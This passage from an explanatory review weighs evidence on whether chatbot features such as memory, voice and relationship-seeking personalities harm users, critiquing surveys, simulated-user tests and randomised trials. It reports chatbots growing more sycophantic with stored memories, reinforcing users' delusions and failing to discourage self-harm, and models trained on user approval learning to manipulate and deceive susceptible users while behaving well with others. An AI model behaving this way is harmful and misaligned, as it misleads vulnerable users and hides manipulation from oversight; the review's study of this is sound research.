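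Among people with the same initial well-being, those who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey did not clearly have lower well-being later, after accounting for later use (standardized estimate −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Intensity at the second survey was clearly associated with lower well-being, with people one standard deviation higher on intensity scoring 0.08 standard deviations lower on well-being.

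The second survey measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time, so the order of events behind the −0.08 link between them is unknown. Someone whose marriage ended between the surveys might feel worse and talk to chatbots more, and adjusting for their earlier happiness would not correct for this. Zhang and colleagues multiply the −0.08 by the link between earlier and later use (0.42) to get an effect of −0.03 through "sustained" use, which has the same weakness. Their equation for later use also leaves out earlier well-being, so it can't estimate how much unhappiness leads people to use chatbots more.

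*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, which followed adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may make them lonelier. If both are true, a correlation between use and loneliness overstates the harm the chatbot does.

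Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots lower well-being by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. People one standard deviation higher on intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time in person went with well-being 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the estimated path through reduced human contact:

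−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

After accounting for time with people, the remaining direct association was −0.06, so human contact accounts for a little over a quarter of the total. According to the abstract, however, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links, presumably because the direct association was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The direct association is uncertain for that reason, but it is still the larger estimate. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the direct association was −0.11 and significant, and the path through human contact was again about −0.02.

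Even the −0.02 may not be an effect of chatbots. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. Some participants may always have spent little time with people, and others may have withdrawn from friends because they were depressed.

Dropout is another problem, since about 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it can't fully correct for unmeasured differences. If heavy users who deteriorated badly were especially likely to drop out, the study would understate the harm.

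### Matching Replika users with other people

Everyone in the Character.AI studies had used a companion app. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared people who took up Replika with people who, as far as their posts showed, had not. They searched Reddit for users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika", treated each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, and collected their posts from the year before and the year after. They did the same for three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people from general forums who had not posted about AI assistants.

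Replika users might have been lonelier to begin with, so the researchers used matching, which tries to compare like with like. It worked in three steps:

1. A statistical model estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on the earlier year's posts. It took into account how often they posted, which words they used, and how often they showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.
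2. The researchers sorted people into bands with similar probabilities.
3. They compared Replika users only with others in the same band, and dropped bands with too few people. This left 1,984 Replika users.

Signs of loneliness rose by 63% to 106% relative to the comparison groups, and signs of suicidal thoughts by 28% to 52%. These relative increases are large, but the signs were uncommon. When Yuan and colleagues compared each group's change over time, the share of a person's posts showing signs of loneliness apparently rose about half a percentage point more than in the comparison groups, and the share showing signs of suicidal thoughts 0.6 to 1.4 points more.

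Matching can only balance what the researchers measured. Suppose a man's wife dies in March, he downloads Replika in April, and he writes about loneliness for the rest of the year. He is matched with someone who wrote similar posts to his over the previous year but has not been bereaved. The effect of the bereavement would then look like an effect of Replika. The matching model uses a whole year of posts, so a crisis in the last few weeks barely changes his score, and one he never wrote about doesn't change it at all. Comparing changes over time removes lasting differences between the groups, but not the effect of a crisis that happens just as someone starts using the app. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such events.

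Their measure of the outcome is also doubtful. Joining a forum about AI companions gives people a reason to write about loneliness, even if they feel no lonelier. A first post may also come months after someone starts using the app, perhaps because something has gone wrong with it. The study period includes February 2023, when Replika removed erotic roleplay and distressed many users, so some of the change may come from losing a feature.

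Even perfect matching would estimate only the effect of Replika as a whole. The comparison with ChatGPT users comes closest to isolating companionship, but the two products differ in character, memory, marketing and much else.

### Who chooses to use voice

Outside researchers rarely have the information about features that OpenAI's records contain. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as users expressing affection or the chatbot calling them by a pet name. Their abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website gives the number as over 4 million.

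One survey covered 4,076 users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. Of the respondents, 1,743 had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the other 2,333 came from a random sample of its users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and some emotional cues were more than twice as common in their conversations. Both groups used voice, so the survey compares levels of use and can't show the effect of voice itself.

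Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never produced a given cue, while a small minority did so in at least half of their conversations. Over the three-month study, some people's conversations became more emotional and others' became less so. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives caused these changes.

In a separate analysis of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were between three and ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. The four-week MIT and OpenAI trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice draws people into emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. The trial's participants were paid and may have behaved differently from ordinary users. Still, the contrast suggests that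 even a tenfold difference between users of two features may come largely from who chooses them.

The same problem affects the link between heavy use and poor well-being. Even in that trial, participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so its finding that the heaviest users became more dependent and socialised less is observational. Long hours might cause the change, result from it, or both. For example, talking late into the night might leave someone tired and isolated, and she might then turn to the chatbot for comfort.

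### What the records would need to contain

To study a feature's effects, researchers need to know who had it and when. Zhang and colleagues could not see Character.AI's model updates or design changes, so they don't know whether the product changed between their two surveys. A company could log the model version and settings for every user, including those who don't report harm.

A study attributing harm to a feature would also need to know how users were faring. Phang and colleagues could link survey answers to conversations for only about 400 people, partly because they analysed only users who wrote mostly in English. Repeating a short well-being survey among people whose chatbot settings are known would be more useful than analysing millions more conversations.

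Users would still choose their own settings. Phang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in emotional cues between people who had given ChatGPT custom instructions, which tell it about the user and how to respond, and people who had not. Custom instructions may make no difference, or they may make conversations more emotional but appeal mostly to people who use ChatGPT for work, and the two effects could cancel out.

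People who turn memory off could be more informative, because researchers can compare the same person before and after. But their reasons for turning it off can make the comparison misleading. Someone who does so because she is worried about her dependence may also start calling her friends, which could explain any improvement. She might also have improved anyway, like people who quit a chatbot at their worst point. Researchers could reduce these problems by asking users for their reasons at the time and looking separately at those who cite something unrelated to their mood, such as a news story about privacy. Even then, people who worry about privacy may differ from other users in how much they confide in a chatbot.

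Comparing versions of a chatbot avoids some of these problems, since the company decides what each version contains. But users often choose their version, by paying for a subscription or trying a new model early. In OpenAI's records, emotional cues were slightly more common in ChatGPT's older voice mode than in Advanced Voice Mode, and Phang and colleagues suggest this may be because people were not yet used to the new mode. A company could prevent users from choosing their version by releasing a new one in some regions before others, provided it did not select the regions based on how people there already used the product.

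## Tests with simulated users

Even with a careful release, a company learns whether a new version harms people only after they have used it. Researchers can avoid exposing people to that risk by testing the chatbot with simulated users. They write a user's messages, or have another language model write them, and run the conversation once with a feature on and once with it off. People or a scoring model then grade the replies. Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, the researchers repeat this over many conversations before comparing average grades.

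In tests with simulated users, researchers assign the settings, so loneliness or illness can't confound the comparison. They can also send the same message with and without memory and read both replies, so they observe both Y(1) and Y(0), which no study of people allows. But these outcomes describe only the reply, and nothing in the test corresponds to the user's health.

The simulated user can follow a fixed script or respond to what the chatbot writes. With a script, both versions of the chatbot receive identical messages, but the user doesn't react to the chatbot's answers. With a responsive user, a small difference between versions can grow over the conversation, as it might with a real user, but the result depends more on how realistically the simulated user behaves.

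### Adding memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested five models using two weeks of real conversations collected from 38 American students. The models gave advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history.

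*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models on messages from invented users. Each message was designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and in the main comparison it followed a one-paragraph profile of the user.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compares how sycophantic a model is when it sees a whole simulated chat and when it sees only the notes that a commercial memory system, such as Mem0, took from that chat. In each chat, a user expresses a plausible misconception, and the model later answers a question on which that misconception would mislead it. The model is sycophantic if it switches to the user's wrong answer on a question it gets right without any context.

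| Test | Comparison | Change in sycophancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Memory profile against no context | Gemini 2.5 Pro +45, Claude Sonnet 4 +33, GPT 4.1 Mini +16, GPT 5.1 no significant change |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | User's profile against no context | Average +7.0, from +0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to +21.4 (GPT-4o Mini) |
| Bensal and colleagues | Mem0's notes against full conversation | GPT-5.2: +35.5 on moral questions, +2.4 on science and medicine |

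The tests define sycophancy differently, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Even within a row, memory is not always the only cause. In the test by Jain and colleagues, the full history added only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude, less than the profile did, although the profile only summarised that history. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, so that condition changed two things at once, and the researchers suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, with 25 points from the full history and no significant change from the profile.

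Bhattacharjee and colleagues included two controls. Using another user's profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated maths and science questions lowered unwarranted agreement by 1.45 points, so extra text alone did not produce the effect in this test. But the researchers wrote each message with a particular user in mind, and most real questions probably have less to do with the user's profile.

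The profile's effect also depended on the rest of the model's context. It was 7.0 points in a fresh chat, 3.9 after a long science conversation and 1.8 after a long conversation in the user's own character. Removing the profile from a long personal conversation would therefore have a much smaller effect than removing it from a fresh chat.

The results from Bensal and colleagues suggest a more specific defect. The chatbot was sycophantic on 5.7% of moral questions when given the full conversation and on 41.2% when given Mem0's notes, so a summary can be worse than the conversation it replaces. Mem0 apparently kept the user's belief and lost the chatbot's objection to it. Sycophancy hardly fell when the chatbot had argued back in the original chat (from 43.7% to 42.1%), but it dropped to 6.9% when the user had also conceded the point. Storing the chatbot's side of the conversation reduced the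 problem. When the user's stored belief was correct, memory often corrected the model's answer. A plaintiff might therefore have a better case against the way a product summarises conversations than against memory itself.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median of 18 models failed about 97% of the sycophancy items when given stored memories. However, the researchers used a search program to find items that models tend to fail, and they counted an item as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. A model that had a one-in-three chance of giving a sycophantic answer on each independent attempt would fail 70% of items under that rule. The more useful result is that failures fell substantially with memory disabled. Giving models only the memories that closely resembled the question cut average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures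 to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%.

### Delusions that grow over many turns

A single question can't show how a chatbot responds as a delusion develops. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that each reply may look harmless even when the whole conversation shows someone becoming psychotic. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench (2025) therefore runs 30 conversations of 20 turns in which another model, Kimi-K2, plays a trusting "seeker". In August 2025, The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported scores of 87 for GPT-5 and 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1, where higher is safer. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) put eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 turns and concluded that all of them had "psychogenic potential", though no human users took part, so the test could not observe anyone becoming psychotic.

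*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) examines how a longer conversation history affects chatbot safety. A researcher played Lee, a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by the same worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. On a risk scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o scored 0.77 with no history, 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro also got worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer, apparently because they had more evidence that Lee was ill. The effect of a long history therefore differs between products. Lee's later messages were also more delusional than his earlier ones, so the test can't separate the effect of the history's length from that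 of its content.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people in the chat-log study described earlier and had each model write the next reply. With 350 earlier messages added, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Even when the study adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour being measured, each extra 100 messages raised delusional replies by about 4 points and relationship-seeking by about 6, with no clear change in sycophancy. Long conversations may therefore cause harm even when sycophancy stays constant.

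In the same test, delusional replies rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. This shows that a maker can reduce the behaviour, but successive models differ in too many ways to attribute the change to one feature.

Adding a single safeguard to an otherwise unchanged model is more informative. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language grew substantially less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to a running estimate of how delusional the user's language had become. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests similar additions, such as having the model assess whether the user is delusional before it answers. It pairs each delusional conversation with one in which the same simulated user is equally distressed but not delusional, to separate the chatbot's reaction to delusion from its reaction to distress.

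### Training on users' approval

Researchers can also train a model on feedback from simulated users, which lets them study a form of engagement tuning without exposing real people to the result. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so the manipulation would barely change an average over all users. Because the researchers built the susceptible users, the experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it.

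Later evidence from real people's ratings is milder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections in which people had chosen between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and often in cases where the user deserved agreement. But when the user's moral claim was wrong, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values. A company that trains on its users' votes may therefore get a more sycophantic model than one that recruits and instructs its raters.

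The Meta team did not train models on these ratings, but in a separate experiment it trained a small model with an AI judge instructed to reward values such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% when trained with a neutral judge and 36.9% when trained with a judge that rewarded the opposite values. The team had picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, while randomly picked values had mixed effects. These small differences don't contradict Williams and Carroll, whose simulated users rewarded manipulation directly.

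### From a worse reply to an injury

Whether a sycophantic reply causes harm depends on who reads it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical paper on psychosis associated with chatbots, states that a causal relationship "has yet to be established". A seven-point rise in unwarranted agreement can't be converted into a number of breakdowns, and only trials with people can test whether one leads to the other. A negative result may be more useful in an individual case. If switching memory off leaves a model's replies unchanged, memory is unlikely to have harmed a user through what the chatbot wrote, though it might still have kept them coming back.

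Simulated users can behave unrealistically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, describes one who reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while continuing to chat. Results also depend on the character being simulated. In Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis*, Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well with Hua's own characters, though it had done poorly with Spiral-Bench's seeker. *SimAI* (2026) tested three models with 42 simulated users and ranked their safety in an order consistent with the human role-play by Nicholls and colleagues. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies used imitations of patients.

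Scoring adds its own errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time on both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, a true rise in sycophantic replies from 10% to 30% would appear as a rise from 26% to 38%, which understates the effect. Errors that depend on the feature are worse. Memory makes replies more personal, and a judge that scored a personal tone as agreement would show an effect where none existed. Moore and colleagues quote an accuracy figure for GPT-5.1, the judge in *DelusionEval*, but it apparently comes from the earlier chat-log study, which used a different model. Human graders are not a perfect standard either. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders agreed less with each other than each did with the scoring model.

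The model under test may also differ from the product people use. Most researchers reach models through a developer interface, which lacks some of the consumer app's instructions and safeguards. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same kinds of conversation both ways and found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the developer interface as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, they found more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT, though the difference was smaller. They used temporary chats to keep conversations separate, so they couldn't test ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a safety report from May 2026, also gives results for the model without the product's surrounding safeguards.

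Companies can also change a model between tests. When tested through the developer interface on Spiral-Bench's prompts, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in August 2025, but Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse in October. That version's name ended in "latest", so researchers could tell that it might change.

Test results can change within weeks even when researchers use a dated model version, which is supposed to stay fixed. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used one dated version of GPT-4o to judge another model's answers while a program learned which styles of answer won. Liu then measured how far styles learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The carryover was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs of an identical protocol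 in June. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update. A fault in the June connection could also explain the zeros, since both batches went through an intermediary service and a rerun through a different service on 27 June found strong carryover again. A researcher who had run only one batch would not have seen the change.

Researchers can protect a comparison from unannounced changes by switching the feature on and off repeatedly within the same few hours, so that any change affects both conditions alike. The result applies to the model as it was that day. For a lawsuit about conversations from early 2025, researchers would need to test the version the user had at the time, and the company may be the only one that still has it.

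## Randomised trials of personality and voice

A randomised trial with real users assigns each person a version of the chatbot at random, so the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, illness and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. A person's distress can't influence which version they get, so reverse causation can't explain a difference between the groups. The groups may still differ slightly by chance, but this matters less as they get larger, and a confidence interval indicates how much of a result chance could plausibly explain.

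A randomised trial tests everything that differs between the assigned versions, which may not match the researchers' label for the difference. If the "warm" version of a chatbot also flatters people more, the trial measures the effect of warmth and flattery together. Randomisation also protects against confounding only if the researchers compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to another. Two four-week trials, one of personality and one of voice, illustrate these limits.

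### Setting the dose of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with one of five levels of relationship-seeking, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory. These three assignments were independent, so all three comparisons could include every participant, with about 400 people at each level of relationship-seeking and about 1,000 for each kind of topic.

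The researchers set the level with a steering vector. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

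When λ (lambda) is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 the software adds one full copy of the vector, at +0.5 it adds half a copy, and at −1 it subtracts a full copy.

To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding one. They trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking answers more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding answers more likely. At the high end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and disclosed more about itself as the conversation went on, while at the low end it was cold and formal.

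A prompt could also tell a model to be "moderately friendly", but the result depends on how the model interprets the phrase, and a user can ask for something else. In tests before the trial, raising λ by one unit increased relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. Prompts asking for equivalent steps increased it by 1.83 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 with GPT-4o. The team then simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for example telling the chatbot to talk like a close friend. The prompted models shifted by about four points and the steered model by less than 0.25.

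Neither test is an entirely reliable guide to the trial. The first compared different models as well as different methods, since only Llama was steered. The second used λ = +1.5 and −1.5, which is stronger steering than any participant's chatbot had, so some participants may have been able to change their chatbot's behaviour slightly through conversation. At λ = 0 there is no steering to counter this influence, and the unsteered Llama was about as easy to influence as the prompted models. Partly for this reason, the main analysis excludes λ = 0 and compares the two positive levels with the two negative ones.

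The results therefore compare a relationship-seeking chatbot with one that researchers deliberately made cold. A company that only stopped its chatbot from claiming feelings might land closer to λ = 0, and could prevent less attachment than the trial's main figures suggest.

The vector also affected sycophancy, one measure of which rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5 in the team's checks. The trial used a narrower range, but its friendlier chatbots were presumably also more sycophantic, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two traits. Researchers could do so by training a second vector for sycophancy and setting the two vectors independently. A loss of competence is a less likely explanation for the results, because scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's across the range used in the trial.

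### What friendliness did

The table shows the average difference between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who used relationship-avoiding ones. Most outcomes are ratings from 0 to 100. The two health scores combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, and are measured in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Difference |
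|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
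| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The friendlier chatbots lost much of their lead in engagement ratings over the month. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly versions fell about as fast as ratings of the cold ones rose. This matters for engagement tuning because companies often train models on people's preferences in a single conversation. This trial suggests that such ratings overstate how engaging people will find a friendly chatbot a month later.

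The dose-response curves, which plot each outcome against λ, mostly rise and then fall. Ratings of appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version scored lower. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine claims too much emotion or experience. The position of the peak is uncertain because the researchers fitted a smooth curve to only five doses. If it lies anywhere between 0 and 1, researchers who compare a chatbot with no relationship-seeking to one with as much as possible might find little difference and conclude that the feature is harmless, even though a moderate version would have had a larger effect.

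Moderate versions are also closer to what companies sell. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama at λ = 0.28. The comparison used single replies to test prompts, so it doesn't show how the products behave in a long conversation.

The finding on sadness comes closest to emotional dependence. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. This changed what the question meant to them, so the rise may reflect the end of the study more than a bond that grew over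 the month.

The researchers also tested behaviour, because ratings are easy to give. At the end, participants learned that the servers would be shut down, and could either finish immediately or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The rate was highest with moderately friendly chatbots but also high with the coldest one, and the average difference between the friendly and cold versions was not significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the others. Some people may therefore have said goodbye out of attachment, and others out of politeness or curiosity.

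Relationship-seeking also raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings by 4.9 points, though most participants still thought AI was not conscious. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme in the accounts of harm that Morrin and colleagues collected. The trial makes it more plausible that a chatbot's personality contributes to this belief, but the increase it found was far too small to amount to delusion.

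The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so friendliness probably didn't change the average by more than that in a month. But if the friendly chatbots had made one person in a hundred worse by two standard deviations and had not affected anyone else, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 SD, too little for this analysis to detect.

The topic of conversation also had effects. Those assigned emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who debated policy (95% interval −0.11 to −0.01). They also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, about three times the effect of a friendly personality. Part of the reliance gap may come from the questions, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice. Someone who has spent a week discussing their career has more reason to answer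 yes than someone who has been arguing about policy. A topic is not a product feature, though a maker could design a chatbot to steer people towards or away from personal subjects.

### One more in every 23

Kirk and colleagues also estimated that one more person would show signs of dependency for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm (NNH), and it is easy to misunderstand.

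The formula is simple:

NNH = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

An NNH of 23 means a difference in risk of 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people with friendly chatbots showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones. So of every 25 people who showed it with a friendly chatbot, about 21 would have been expected to show it with a cold one too. The chance that friendliness was responsible in any one of those 25 cases is therefore about 17%, using the formula for the probability of causation.

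The researchers counted people as showing signs of dependency, the "harm" here, if their ratings of liking for the chatbot trended down over the month while their ratings of sadness at the end of each week trended up. The idea comes from research on addiction, in which people can keep wanting a drug they enjoy less and less. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it would include someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while their enjoyment fell from 80 to 78, but exclude someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 90 if they liked the chatbot more every week. No clinician examined the participants, 23% of whom fell into the category.

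Enjoyment was also more likely to fall in the friendly group because people liked the friendly chatbots more at the start. Their ratings had further to fall, while ratings of the cold chatbots had more room to rise. At the end of the month, people on average still found the friendly versions more engaging. The higher rate of "dependency" may therefore partly repeat the finding that the novelty wore off.

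The statistical evidence for the difference is weaker than it looks. Kirk and colleagues predicted that relationship-seeking would make the pattern more common, and tested only for an increase. When the result goes in the predicted direction, a one-sided test like this gives half the p-value of the usual two-sided test, so their p-value of 0.025 would become about 0.05. The matching 95% confidence interval starts at about zero, so the difference in risk could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 9 percentage points, which corresponds to an NNH of anywhere from about 12 to infinity.

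A one-sided test is defensible if nobody would care about a decrease, but here a decrease would have meant that cold chatbots were the riskier design.

The result is stronger when people who discussed emotional topics with friendly chatbots are compared with people who debated policy with cold ones (NNH = 11, one-sided p = 0.002). Combining a friendly chatbot with emotional topics may be closer to how people use companion apps, but this comparison is less useful for attributing harm to a single feature because the groups differed in both chatbot and topic.

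### One session or a month

The researchers ran a second trial alongside the first, with 1,506 other people who had a single session and answered a further survey about a month later. Within each trial, they randomly assigned the chatbot's personality and the kind of topic, but they did not randomly assign people to the trials. As Kirk and colleagues point out, any comparison between the single-session group and the month-long group is therefore observational, and it calls for the same caution as a survey.

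People were about twice as likely to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after a single session. A month of conversation may have made them more attached, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may also differ from people who sign up for one, for instance in how much they enjoy talking to chatbots or how conscientious they are.

By the end of the month, people who had discussed emotional topics had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while people who had debated policy had better emotional health than either. Kirk and colleagues infer that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit they could have had from other conversations, and may not have made their emotional health worse in absolute terms. This is the most reassuring reading of the results on emotional topics, but it also depends on the single-session group being a good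 stand-in for the others. The paper gives the benefit of policy debates as 0.09 SD with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. An ordinary confidence interval would be centred on the estimate, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

The trials also differ in timing. A month of relationship-seeking raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, whereas a single session had no significant effect (+1.3 points). Repetition may not explain the difference, because the month-long group answered on the day of their last conversation and the single-session group answered about a month after theirs. One session might have had an effect that wore off. To test repetition, researchers would need to randomly assign people from one pool to one session or twenty, and question everyone at the same interval after their last session.

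### Voice, text and the minutes between them

The voice trial shows how a sound design can still produce a misleading result in the analysis. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, making nine groups. They asked participants to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Questionnaires measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of life.

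The researchers instructed the neutral voice chatbot to be more professional and the engaging voice chatbot to be more responsive and expressive, but left the text chatbot with ChatGPT's default behaviour. These instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, so a difference between text and either voice could come from the sound or from the personality. The researchers could have isolated the effect of sound by giving a text group and a voice group the same instructions.

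The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. On a five-point scale, the coefficient for dependence was −0.11 for the engaging voice and −0.07 for the neutral one. However, the researchers had adjusted these results for the time each person spent with the chatbot, and people who spent longer did worse on all four measures.

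Time spent with the chatbot depended partly on which version people were assigned. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time spent therefore means controlling for something the treatment could have changed, a mistake that Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warn against.

Suppose that half the people in each group are keen on chatbots and half are not, and that the keen people score higher on dependence whichever version they use. Voice makes everyone talk for two minutes longer, but neither voice nor talking time affects dependence.

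| Invented group | Kind of person | Minutes a day | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary | 4 | 1.2 |
| Text | Keen | 6 | 2.0 |
| Voice | Ordinary | 6 | 1.2 |
| Voice | Keen | 8 | 2.0 |

The average score is 1.6 in both groups, so a simple comparison correctly finds no effect. Among people who talk for six minutes, however, the text users are the keen ones, who score 2.0, and the voice users are the ordinary ones, who score 1.2, so voice appears to reduce dependence by 0.8. The same analysis makes each extra minute appear to add 0.4. Both effects are artefacts, and they match the pattern in the March paper, where voice looked protective and time looked harmful. The paper's analysis also adjusted for people's first scores, which should have reduced the problem, but those scores can't capture everything that makes someone keen.

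Adjusting for time also leaves out any harm that voice does by keeping people talking longer. The March paper gives a coefficient of 0.10 for the link between time and dependence. If that is per daily minute, as the paper's graphs suggest, and if the link is causal, the engaging voice's extra 1.81 minutes would add 0.18 points. Adding this to the adjusted figure of −0.11 gives an overall effect of +0.07, which would make the voice look slightly harmful rather than protective. The causal assumption is doubtful because people chose how long to talk, so the calculation shows only how easily the sign can change.

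Fang and colleagues later revised the paper as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), and its abstract reports that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". The main analysis now apparently adjusts for participants' initial scores, age and gender, but no longer for time. This analysis is better because it compares the randomly assigned groups.

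The earlier finding still appears in Phang and colleagues' April 2025 report on the same trial, which lists among its main results that voice was associated with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration". A company could quote that sentence to defend a voice feature, and a reader who missed the last five words would mistake it for the result of a randomised comparison.

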